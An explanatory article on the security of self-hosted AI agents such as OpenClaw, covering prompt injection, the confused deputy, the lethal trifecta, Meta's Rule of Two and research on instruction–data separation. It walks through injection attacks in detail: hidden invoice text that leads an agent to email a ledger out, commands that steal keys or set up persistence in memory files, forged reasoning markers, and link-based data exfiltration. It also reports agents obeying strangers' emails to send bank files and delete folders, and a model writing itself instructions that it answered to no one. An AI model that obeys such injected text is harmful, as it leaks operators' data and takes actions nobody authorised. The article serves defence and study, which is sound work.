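# Securing self-hosted AI agents with shell, email and chat access, and why prompt injection remains unsolved

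## How a self-hosted agent works and whom it trusts

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that a person runs on their own computer or rented server to let a language model execute shell commands, read and send email, reply in chat apps, and keep notes between sessions. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it runs the model in a loop, supplying its input, finding the requests in its output, and carrying them out. "Agent" refers to the model and this software together. The operator is the person who installs the agent, owns its accounts, and has the right to command it.

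A self-hosted agent is useful because it reads incoming text and acts on it. Much of that text comes from other people, and it reaches the same model that can act with the operator's permissions. Some of it may be a prompt injection, text that makes a model act on an attacker's instruction, and nobody has found a way to make a model ignore every such instruction. The damage an injection can do depends on which text the model sees, who wrote it, and what the surrounding software will then do at the model's request.

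OpenClaw is the best-documented project of this type. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, then renamed it Clawdbot, Moltbot and, at the end of January 2026, OpenClaw. In February, he announced in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation and stay open source. By early March it had 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports changes including those to installation, memory, skills, plugins and security. In September, Watt (2026) announced the software company's backing in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. Releases have continued since, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

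### The loop

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages of a run as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. A run starts when a message arrives and the software matches it to a stored conversation, called a session. The software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at that step: standing rules, the conversation so far, notes, and any content the agent has fetched. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it has no access to the history or to its own capabilities unless the software includes them in the context, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains.

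The model outputs either a plain-text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. For a tool call, the software checks the parameters against the tool's specification, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without another tool call. The software then delivers the reply and saves the transcript. By default, OpenClaw allows a single attempt by a model to run for up to 48 hours.

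The model can only request actions on the machine, and the operator can set rules that check each request before it is carried out. But tool results come back as text in the same context as the operator's instructions. When the agent fetches a web page, the model reads what the page's author wrote alongside those instructions.

### The parts of OpenClaw

The gateway is a continuously running process that connects the other parts of the system. It holds the chat connections, configuration, credentials and the interface for controlling the agent, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and it will not listen on any other address without a working method of authentication.

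People mostly talk to the agent through chat apps. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage among the channels. The operator can also pair other devices with the gateway so that the agent can run commands on them. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats those commands as the operator's own actions. The tools OpenClaw lists let the agent run shell commands on the host machine, send messages through the connected channels, read and write files in a workspace folder, fetch any web address, schedule tasks, and use connected services.

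The agent's memory is a set of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software loads several of them into the context on every turn, including AGENTS.md (working rules), SOUL.md (personality), USER.md (facts about the operator) and MEMORY.md (a long-term summary). The default limit is 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total. Daily notes stay on disk until the model retrieves them with a search tool. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by the research group Bau Lab, notes that the agent can also edit these files, so the model itself wrote some of the text that is loaded on every turn, which makes the files an obvious target for attackers.

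According to Bau Lab, the agent starts running when it receives a message, when a "heartbeat" fires roughly every 30 minutes, or when a scheduled task is due. Heartbeats and scheduled tasks start it without anyone having just typed anything.

A skill is an installable package for teaching the agent a task. It contains a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes code. To save space, the context includes only each skill's name, description and location, and the model opens the full file when a task requires it. ClawHub is the project's public registry of skills.

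The context also includes a short safety reminder from OpenClaw's developers, with instructions not to seek power or get around oversight. The developers call this text advisory, which means it may influence the model but does not enforce those instructions.

Most of this is not specific to OpenClaw. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, runs the same kind of loop. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes how it assembles a prompt and a list of tools, calls the model, executes the model's tool calls and keeps the history. The file names also overlap, since Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* lists SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md and USER.md. Both projects have the same basic exposure, though their defences differ in detail.

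### An invoice agent, step by step

Suppose the operator runs a small business and asks the agent, in a private chat, to file the invoices that arrive by email and post a summary in the team's chat every Friday.

When that message arrives, the context already contains text from several sources. OpenClaw's developers wrote the base prompt, and they or plugin developers wrote the tool descriptions. The rules and notes come from the operator and, in part, from the model. Each skill's publisher wrote its description. The operator's request is added to this text. The model responds with two tool calls, one to add a line to MEMORY.md about where invoices go and the other to create a scheduled job for Friday afternoon.

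Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to a Gmail account that the agent monitors. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes how Google notifies a small watcher program, which forwards the email to the gateway, and the gateway starts a separate run for each email. The watcher forwards all inbox mail but skips the spam folder. A template turns the email into a message for the model, with slots for the sender, subject, snippet and body. The operator wrote perhaps one sentence of that message, telling the model what to do with the email, and the supplier wrote the rest. Anyone who knows the address could send text to the model in the same way.

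This run's context doesn't include Monday's chat, but it does include the line in MEMORY.md, so the model has the information it needs. It requests tool calls to save the invoice in the right folder and to add a row to a ledger with the supplier's name, the amount and a description. The tools return short confirmations. If the invoice is a PDF, another call has to fetch and read it, and the supplier's text enters the context a second time, as a tool result.

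On Friday the scheduler starts a run. The context contains the standing files and the job's instruction, which the model wrote on Monday from the operator's request. The model requests the ledger and receives its rows. The file and its format are the agent's own, but suppliers chose the names and descriptions in it. The model writes a summary, and the gateway posts it in the team's chat.

Nothing goes wrong in this version, but the context contained text written by outsiders during both runs that the operator did not watch. In the Friday run, that text no longer looked like an email from outside.

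The example uses the simplest arrangement, a single agent that has all the tools and does everything. For mail, OpenClaw instead recommends a restricted reader agent with almost no tools. It advises operators to treat sending Gmail to a more capable agent as a security decision.

### One operator per gateway

OpenClaw supports one operator per gateway, or one team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

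The restriction exists because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the operator gave that agent. With default settings, an agent running outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what commands can reach) can also read and search the conversations of every other agent on the gateway. Session identifiers only route messages and do not prove who is writing. OpenClaw also tells operators to treat anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. In the invoice case, if the agent also answers questions in the team's chat, any member can in principle have it open the ledger or run a command, unless the operator restricts what it does there.

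Within that boundary, the OpenClaw project ranks its defences. Identity comes first. The operator decides who may talk to the agent, either by pairing each new sender or by keeping an allowlist of the only senders the gateway accepts. Scope comes second and covers the groups, tools and devices the agent can reach. The model comes last. The project assumes that someone can manipulate the model, and calls for a design that limits what manipulation can achieve. It describes the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

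Because of this assumption, OpenClaw closes without action any report that demonstrates only prompt injection, such as a hostile email that makes the model run a command. To count as a vulnerability, the attack must also get past a tool policy, an authentication check or a sandbox.

A flaw from May 2026 affected the guard meant to stop the model from making lasting changes to the gateway's configuration. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable entry point, which would normally lower the severity. According to OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, the project still rated the flaw "high" because the model is "not a trusted principal" and this guard was the explicit boundary between model and operator.

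The policy is defensible because no patch to OpenClaw could make a model refuse every hostile instruction, so a report asking for one could never be closed. But the policy also depends on having a boundary to cross. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without a sandbox or an approval prompt, which the project describes as intentional for a single trusted operator. If an email steers the model into stealing files in that configuration, it bypasses no boundary, and the theft counts as expected behaviour. The same theft would count as a vulnerability if it broke through a sandbox.

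The operator therefore has to set the boundaries. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* lists tool policy, command approval, sandboxing and channel allowlists as the hard enforcement. It also calls the choice of a strong model the "first and cheapest layer", which seems slightly at odds with "model last". The two are compatible if a strong model is meant to make successful attacks less likely, and the rest of the design is meant to limit the damage when one succeeds anyway.

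### Three ways in

Jin and colleagues sort attackers by whether they enter through a chat channel, content the agent retrieves, a skill, or a device posing as a legitimate one. It makes sense for an operator choosing defences to merge the first two categories and widen the last to cover any direct connection to the gateway.

An attacker who reaches the gateway through an exposed network port, a stolen password or a falsely paired device can gain the operator's authority without involving the model. Conventional software security measures work against this kind of attack. The operator keeps the port closed, requires authentication and installs patches.

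Getting the agent to read malicious text takes much less effort. The attacker can message the agent directly or put instructions in a web page, document or email that it will open. Attacking the invoice agent this way takes one email. The attack works only if the model follows the instructions, which it may not do. Restricting who can message the agent helps only against direct messages. OpenClaw warns that injection remains possible even if only the operator can message the agent, because the content it reads can carry the instructions.

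The operator chooses to install a skill, and its text reaches the model as guidance on how to do a task, rather than as material to process, like an email. Any code in the package can do harm without manipulating the model.

Jin and colleagues also consider another user of the same installation a possible attacker. OpenClaw's trust model declares that case unsupported, but this does not protect teams that share a gateway anyway.

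### What self-hosting changes

When a company runs an assistant as a service, commands typically run on the company's servers and its engineers apply fixes for everyone. A self-hosted agent can use the operator's own machine, including whatever files and saved logins are on it. The gateway stores the keys to the mail, chat and model accounts. Operators must also install updates themselves, so the fix for the May flaw protects only those who have updated. In exchange, the operator decides which tools the agent has, what those tools can reach, and where the transcripts are kept.

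The operator of a self-hosted agent chooses the model provider, which is often a remote company. The software sends that provider each assembled context, so with a remote provider the text of the invoices leaves the machine, along with the notes and rules around it. OpenClaw can also use models on the operator's own hardware, but a model that fits on a home computer is usually small, and the OpenClaw project warns that smaller models are easier to steer with hostile text. Keeping the data at home may therefore make the agent easier to hijack. For operators who accept that risk, the project recommends read-only tools, strong sandboxing, minimal access to files and strict allowlists.

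## What prompt injection is and when it does harm

A prompt injection is text that makes the model act for an attacker. An attacker is anyone who uses text to command the agent without the right to do so, which can include a supplier who is allowed to send it email. If the model only summarises a hostile email, as the operator asked, the attempt has failed.

An injection is direct when the attacker messages the agent, for example in a group chat where it answers questions. It is indirect when the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, a PDF or an email. An indirect attacker doesn't need access to the agent, just a reasonable guess about what it will read.

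The programmer Simon Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a set phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so again when Goodside warned in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

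Willison named the attack after SQL injection, which targets websites that use the database language SQL. A careless site builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can change what the command does. Developers were building prompts for GPT-3 in the same way, by pasting a user's text into their own. Sites can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped language models would get a similar fix, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architectures of the time, because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text.

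In Goodside's examples, the person using the model supplied the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described the indirect form. Developers had begun to feed models content from outside sources and let them call other services, so an attacker could reach a user remotely. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

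### Neighbouring problems

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past a model's safety training. Willison (2024) separates the two in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He calls an attack prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. But according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

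The distinction matters to an operator because a model can be hard to jailbreak and still easy to misuse. Much safety training teaches models to refuse requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb. A request to email a ledger to an accountant is normal, and does harm only if the wrong person made it. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw, notes that a model that would never write offensive text might still run a command that deletes critical files.

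Unlike an ordinary software exploit, which depends on a bug that a patch can remove, prompt injection works on software that runs exactly as its developers intended. Some attacks on agents are hard to classify. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to unpack an archive and then run code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, first treated this as prompt injection. After a reader objected, he agreed that it was something else, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction from a website. Instead, the attacker had prepared the folder in which the agent ran its code.

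Attackers can also deceive the operator directly. If the agent correctly files an invoice with a fraudster's account number on it, the agent has done its job, though the operator may fall for ordinary invoice fraud. But if text in the invoice makes the agent leave a bank's warning out of its summary, that is prompt injection, even though the harm comes only when the operator acts on the summary.

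Agents also do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database. Willison treats this as a separate problem and worries about it less than about injection. A sandbox can limit both kinds of damage. But an agent that rarely makes mistakes may still be vulnerable to injection, because an attacker can keep trying until some wording works.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in training, while condensing its work so far to save space, had added instructions telling itself that it answered to no company or government. Willison called this a self-generated prompt injection, but it falls outside the definition used here because there was no attacker. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards.

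### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name for the underlying problem, the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, but customers did not. If a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

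University lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, attribute the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's directory because the customer had asked it to, and to the billing file because of its own role. The system did not record which authority the compiler was using at a given moment. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

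An agent is in the same position, with broader powers. When the invoice agent requests an email, the gateway can check that the agent may send email, but this doesn't show whether the request came from the operator or a supplier. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns companies that a valid credential might let an agent into a system but doesn't show which actions anyone authorised, so security teams have to verify who the agent is acting for.

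Programmers can fix a compiler like Tymshare's because the customer supplies the file name in a defined place, so the system can check it against the customer's permissions. A model's tool call has no such traceable origin, because the model produces it from everything in its context. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), and argues that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection attacks but may never eliminate them.

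David C also cites a design rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier is entitled to do little more than deliver an invoice, so under this rule a run that reads a supplier's email shouldn't be able to open the ledger or email arbitrary addresses.

### A hostile invoice, step by step

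Suppose an attacker takes over the mailbox of one of the operator's suppliers and sends an invoice that looks normal. The attacker has added a fake filing rule to the text, perhaps in white letters on a white background. Under this rule, a copy of the ledger must go to an outside accountant, whose address the attacker controls.

The gateway starts a run for the email as usual. The context contains the operator's instruction for incoming mail, the line in MEMORY.md about where invoices go, and the attacker's passage, all of which are about handling invoices. The model correctly requests tool calls to save the invoice and add a row to the ledger. If it also treats the attacker's passage as a rule, it requests the contents of the ledger, which come back as a tool result. It then requests an email to the attacker's address with the ledger rows as the body.

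The software checks that this request has the right format and that the agent has permission to use the email tool. Both checks pass, so it sends the email. Until then the attack consisted only of text, so a filter looking for malicious code would have found none. The invoice is also in the right folder, so the operator has no obvious reason to look at the transcript.

If the agent has a shell, injected text can also lead it to run commands. Shan and colleagues describe a project report attached to an email, with hidden instructions disguised as a system notice. When a developer asks the agent to summarise the report, it also reads the instructions, which are to collect the machine's environment variables and upload them to an outside server. These variables often contain passwords and service keys. Some of the models the researchers connected to OpenClaw ran such commands in a test setup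 that intercepted network requests.

The attacker can also target the Friday run by putting the instruction in the invoice's description, which the agent copies into the ledger. If the model follows the instruction when it reads the ledger, the agent could post a false announcement in the team's chat from an account the team trusts.

Jin and colleagues group attackers' aims into redirecting the agent's task, stealing data, and triggering destructive actions such as deleting files. A single email could serve any of these aims, depending on which tools the agent has.

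### Two demonstrations on OpenClaw

Two tests of OpenClaw, both published on 3 February 2026, carried out attacks like these in full. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, ran one of them. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) placed an injection in a web page and had a user ask the agent to summarise the page. The model requested a shell command that downloaded and ran a script from the researchers' server. With its default settings, OpenClaw executed the command without asking the user for approval or confining it to a sandbox.

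To make the attack more reliable, the researchers imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate the model's own reasoning from other text. Their script then added instructions to a file that the agent loads in later sessions, which made the agent contact their server for new tasks every 30 minutes. They used one of those tasks to obtain the keys and tokens that OpenClaw stored in plain text, including those for the model provider and messaging apps.

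McCauley and colleagues don't name the model they used or report how many attempts they made, so their demonstration is good evidence of what an attacker gains once a model complies, but no evidence of how often that happens. The default settings that let the command run have not changed.

The other test is closer to the invoice case. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes a test of OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with a throwaway Gmail account and some fake files. The model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, running locally on a gaming PC. Every five minutes, a scheduled job prompted the agent to read and summarise an unread email.

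The reporter then sent an email from an address the agent had never seen, asking it to find some bank details and send them back. The model listed the files in the Documents folder, chose a fake bank statement, and emailed it to the sender as an attachment. The attacker only had to supply a goal, and the model worked out which file to send, which commands to run and how to reply, as it would for an operator.

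Qwen3 also followed the instructions in two further emails without raising any concern. One asked the agent to delete the whole Documents folder, supposedly to help hide a birthday surprise, and the other asked it to download and run a script to fix an unspecified computer problem.

The reporter repeated the tests with other inexpensive models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini emailed the bank details and ran commands as readily as Qwen3. GPT-5-nano read the financial documents but always asked for confirmation before going further, which stopped the attack because nobody was there to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Flash refused to delete documents or run scripts without confirmation. Both were willing to look for the bank details, but the test hit a usage limit before either reached the point of sending them.

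These were informal trials of small models, and the article doesn't give the number of runs for each. The newer models resisted better, which fits the view that the choice of model affects the odds of an injection succeeding. But even the more cautious models usually opened the files, and with a remote model, opening a file is enough to send its contents to the provider.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

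In both demonstrations the model did what an outsider wanted, but the harm depended on what else the agent could reach. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

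That route is hard to close because fetching a web page also sends information to the server that hosts it. To limit this, Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude chat app to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared as links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this restriction with a website that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. The model spelled out personal details by following one link after another, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

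Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a limit for designers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as deleting a file or making a booking. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires that a person approve the agent's actions or that another reliable check supervise them. An email assistant could stay within the limit by reading mail only from trusted senders, by running in an environment without sensitive data, or by sending new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

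The two accounts treat untrusted content the same way, but Meta's other conditions are broader. They cover sensitive systems as well as private data, and changing state as well as sending something out. Any agent that meets Willison's three conditions therefore breaks Meta's limit, but so do some agents that can't leak anything. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader version because his own covers only data theft.

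### Two hard cases

An agent that reads email and can delete files could wipe a folder because of an email like Android Authority's birthday message, even if it has no way to send anything out. The lethal trifecta doesn't cover this danger, since stolen data couldn't leave. Meta's rule does if the files matter, because the agent then processes untrusted content, has access to something sensitive and can change it. If the agent can reach only disposable copies in a sandbox, it has two of the three properties, and the attacker can destroy little of value.

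An agent with no secrets but a trusted chat identity is harder to classify. Suppose it reads public web pages and posts summaries in a company chat where colleagues trust its messages. It has no private data, so the trifecta doesn't apply, but an injected instruction could still make it announce new payment details for a supplier or post a link to a fake login page. Read literally, Meta's rule also seems to permit this agent, because it combines untrusted content with external communication but has nothing obviously sensitive.

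Willison raised the general form of this objection to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without access to private systems or data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the access property covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without such access may write to and communicate with systems freely, but only those that don't matter to the user's security.

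On Ayzenberg's reading, the company chat is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. That is the right answer, but it makes the rule less mechanical, because the operator has to imagine what an attacker could do with a system to decide whether it is sensitive. A chat account is easy to overlook because it contains no secrets. David C suggests a more direct test, which is to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to each tool. With the chat account, an attacker could send a convincing message to everyone in the company.

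An agent that satisfies the Rule of Two can still mislead its operator. Meta's rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta considers a less serious result of injection. The harm depends on what the operator does with the answer.

### Why the usual agent meets every condition

An email account can satisfy all the conditions by itself. Strangers can write to it, it holds private correspondence and password-reset messages, and it can send mail to anyone. A shell on the host also lets the agent read, change or upload the operator's files and stored keys. Chat gives outsiders another possible way to reach the agent and gives the agent an identity that other people trust. McCauley and colleagues found all three parts of the lethal trifecta in OpenClaw.

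It is hard to remove a condition by switching off one tool, because the tools overlap. If the operator disables outgoing email but leaves an unrestricted shell, a command can still upload a file. If only the operator can use chat, attackers can still reach the agent through the inbox and the web. Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta altogether, because no vendor can block the routes by which data could leave a combination it didn't design.

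Meta requires an operator who wants to keep all the tools to supervise the agent. But the invoice agent runs in the background, and Meta acknowledges that human approval is disruptive or ineffective for such processes.

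## Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

When the invoice agent emails the ledger to a stranger, the model has treated a supplier's text as if the operator had written it. The usual explanation of why developers can't rule this out has four premises:

1. The operator's rules, the current request and any fetched text reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. The model learns from training which parts of that sequence to obey, and nothing outside the model enforces the distinction.
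3. A useful agent often has to act on what it reads.
4. Attackers can reword an instruction without limit, while training covers finitely many cases.

If all four premises are true, training alone can't guarantee that a model will ignore every injected instruction. Even then, attacks might not succeed often, and some of the premises hold only for certain tasks or models.

### One sequence of tokens

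Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In a standard language model, the word "pay" gets the same embedding whether the operator or a supplier typed it. The model's attention layers then update each token's numbers with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. When the model chooses the first word of a tool call, that mix can draw on the operator's request, the notes in MEMORY.md and the supplier's email at once.

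Vocabulary doesn't help a model tell instructions from data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared collections of developers' instructions with 50,000 messages from users. Depending on how the software split the text into tokens, 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages.

The premise is accurate for standard models, but it doesn't by itself show that a model can't reliably tell instructions from data. A person can read a letter that quotes another letter without confusing the two writers. A model also gets clues about who wrote what from the position of the text and the markers around it, though having these clues doesn't guarantee that it uses them reliably.

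### What parameterised queries fixed

SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, has a reliable fix. Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier by name and pastes the name into a database command. The database parses the whole string, using the grammar of SQL to work out which parts are commands and which are values. A quotation mark in the right place can end the value early, and the database then treats the rest of the visitor's text as part of the command.

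With a parameterised query, the site first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database parses this command, which fixes the operation it will run. The site sends the name separately, and the database puts it in the placeholder without parsing it. If a visitor types an SQL command instead of a name, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none. Nobody has to recognise the input as malicious because, as David C points out, the database can't interpret it as an instruction, whatever it contains.

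This works because SQL has a grammar that assigns every character a role, whereas English has no grammar that separates orders from information. "Send a copy to our accountant" is a request in an email, an example in a training manual and evidence in a fraud report. The imperative form doesn't reliably identify instructions either, since a statement such as "invoices over €5,000 go to the auditor" also works as one.

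A model also predicts each token from all the text so far, with no earlier step that fixes which parts are commands. A developer can label the slot for an email in the prompt, as OpenClaw's mail template does, but the label is more text for the model to interpret. David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it leads people with experience in web security to expect an equivalent fix.

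### Markers that a model can disregard

Before each call to the model, software wraps every message in markers that identify it as a system rule, a user message, the model's own output or a tool result. Many of these markers are special tokens, vocabulary items reserved for this purpose. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system rules outrank user messages and tool results carry no authority.

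Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can type the same markers into an email. That is true of ordinary text delimiters, but it is true of special tokens only if the software converts typed copies into real tokens. The software can prevent this by removing the copies, as OpenClaw does, or by encoding them as ordinary characters. A marker then reliably shows which channel a piece of text came through, but it still doesn't force the model to treat the text accordingly.

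Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models use the markers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

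They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning tokens an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as coming from the user. Writing style affected the model's internal representation in the same way as the markers, and had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

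An attacker can exploit this by imitating the style of a trusted source. Ye and colleagues gave an agent shell access and a file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload the file. An ordinary fake command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on the weakest. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, success rose to 56–70% on every model.

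In a related test with harmful chat requests, the forged reasoning worked almost as well when its argument was absurd. Rewording the reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the style caused much of the effect.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. This may go too far, given how rarely the ordinary fake commands worked. They argue that models resist those commands because they recognise familiar attacks, not because they track where the text came from. The tests used OpenAI models from 2025, so the exact rates are dated, but the results still support the premise that models learn the distinction. Software outside the model can still block a tool call, which limits what the agent does but doesn't change which text the model follows.

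### When the agent should follow what it reads

An agent that ignored every instruction in the text it reads would be safe from injection but often useless. Suppose a customer emails to request a copy of an invoice, and the operator tells the agent to "do what the email asks". The agent has to follow the customer's instructions to complete the task. If the customer also requests another customer's invoices, the agent should refuse that part, even though both requests have the same form and sender. The operator would want the agent to fulfil the first request but not the second, and never said so.

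Many routine tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, mentions agents that learn from a web page how to use a service, or that follow the page's links. Installing a software package usually means following its publisher's instructions. For such tasks, an agent needs a way to find new instructions in the data and decide which to follow.

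Web browsers face a similar problem when they load code from other sites, but they can usually identify the address a script came from and confine it. With an agent, it is hard to establish where an instruction came from, and the instruction hierarchy does not always limit that instruction's authority.

How far this premise applies depends on the task. An agent filing an invoice needs only a name, an amount and a date, and can ignore every request in the email. Operators can avoid part of the problem by assigning narrow tasks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". It adds that specific instructions make attacks harder but don't remove the risk, since a model that should treat an email purely as data may still obey instructions in it.

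### Unlimited wordings and finite training

David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe how attackers get past classifiers by changing a text's formatting, script, individual characters, word boundaries or language while keeping its meaning.

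Training is less brittle than a list of phrases because a model can generalise from the attacks it has seen to attacks it hasn't, though it may not generalise far enough. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Heads of Security*, starting with a standard set of fixed injections, none of which worked on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They then trained small attacker models to rewrite the injections, rewarding them when a target model complied. On goals held back from this training, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the attack success rate rose from 0% with the fixed set to 36% with an attacker trained against it.

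OpenAI used the same approach on the agent in its Atlas browser. Its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then released a new version of the model trained against the attacks it had found. Repeating this process makes attacks harder to find, but it can't establish that none are left.

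### A claimed proof of inseparability

Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that models of the standard design cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection. They describe an agent as a function that takes a sequence of embeddings, with a trusted part followed by an untrusted part, and returns probabilities over possible actions. Some outputs count as control decisions, namely whether to refuse, whether to authorise a tool call, where to route a request and whether to write to memory.

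They then define a security property called Semantic-Faithful Control. A model has this property if, given the same trusted text, any two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task lead to the same control decisions. For example, re-encoding an email as a string of letters and digits, or adding meaningless characters to the end, shouldn't change whether the model calls a tool.

The proof assumes that trusted and untrusted text go through the same processing, that no unchangeable label of origin keeps them apart, and that the control decisions come out of this shared processing. It also assumes that the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, and that each meaning has an infinite or enormous number of possible encodings. The argument then has four steps:

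1. Nobody can recover the origin of a text with certainty from overlapping representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guesser errs at a rate of ½ × (1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, for example, the error rate is 5%.
2. Untrusted text influences control decisions, because attention mixes it into the positions from which the model computes them.
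3. Training covers a finite number of encodings of any given meaning, and correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.
4. Therefore no mechanism that works only inside the shared processing can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

The first step uses a standard formula but depends on the overlap. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, because the same word has the same embedding everywhere. But a model's output depends on representations of words in context, which also reflect position and markers. Pant and colleagues assume that these representations overlap too, although they also write that their main result doesn't need their assumptions. They support the assumption with measurements of the average distance between representations of developers' instructions and users' messages in one small model. Those measurements can't show that the representations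 overlap, because two groups can be close together without overlapping.

The second step is correct but weak. Any model that summarises an email must let the email influence its output, but that doesn't mean the model obeys the email.

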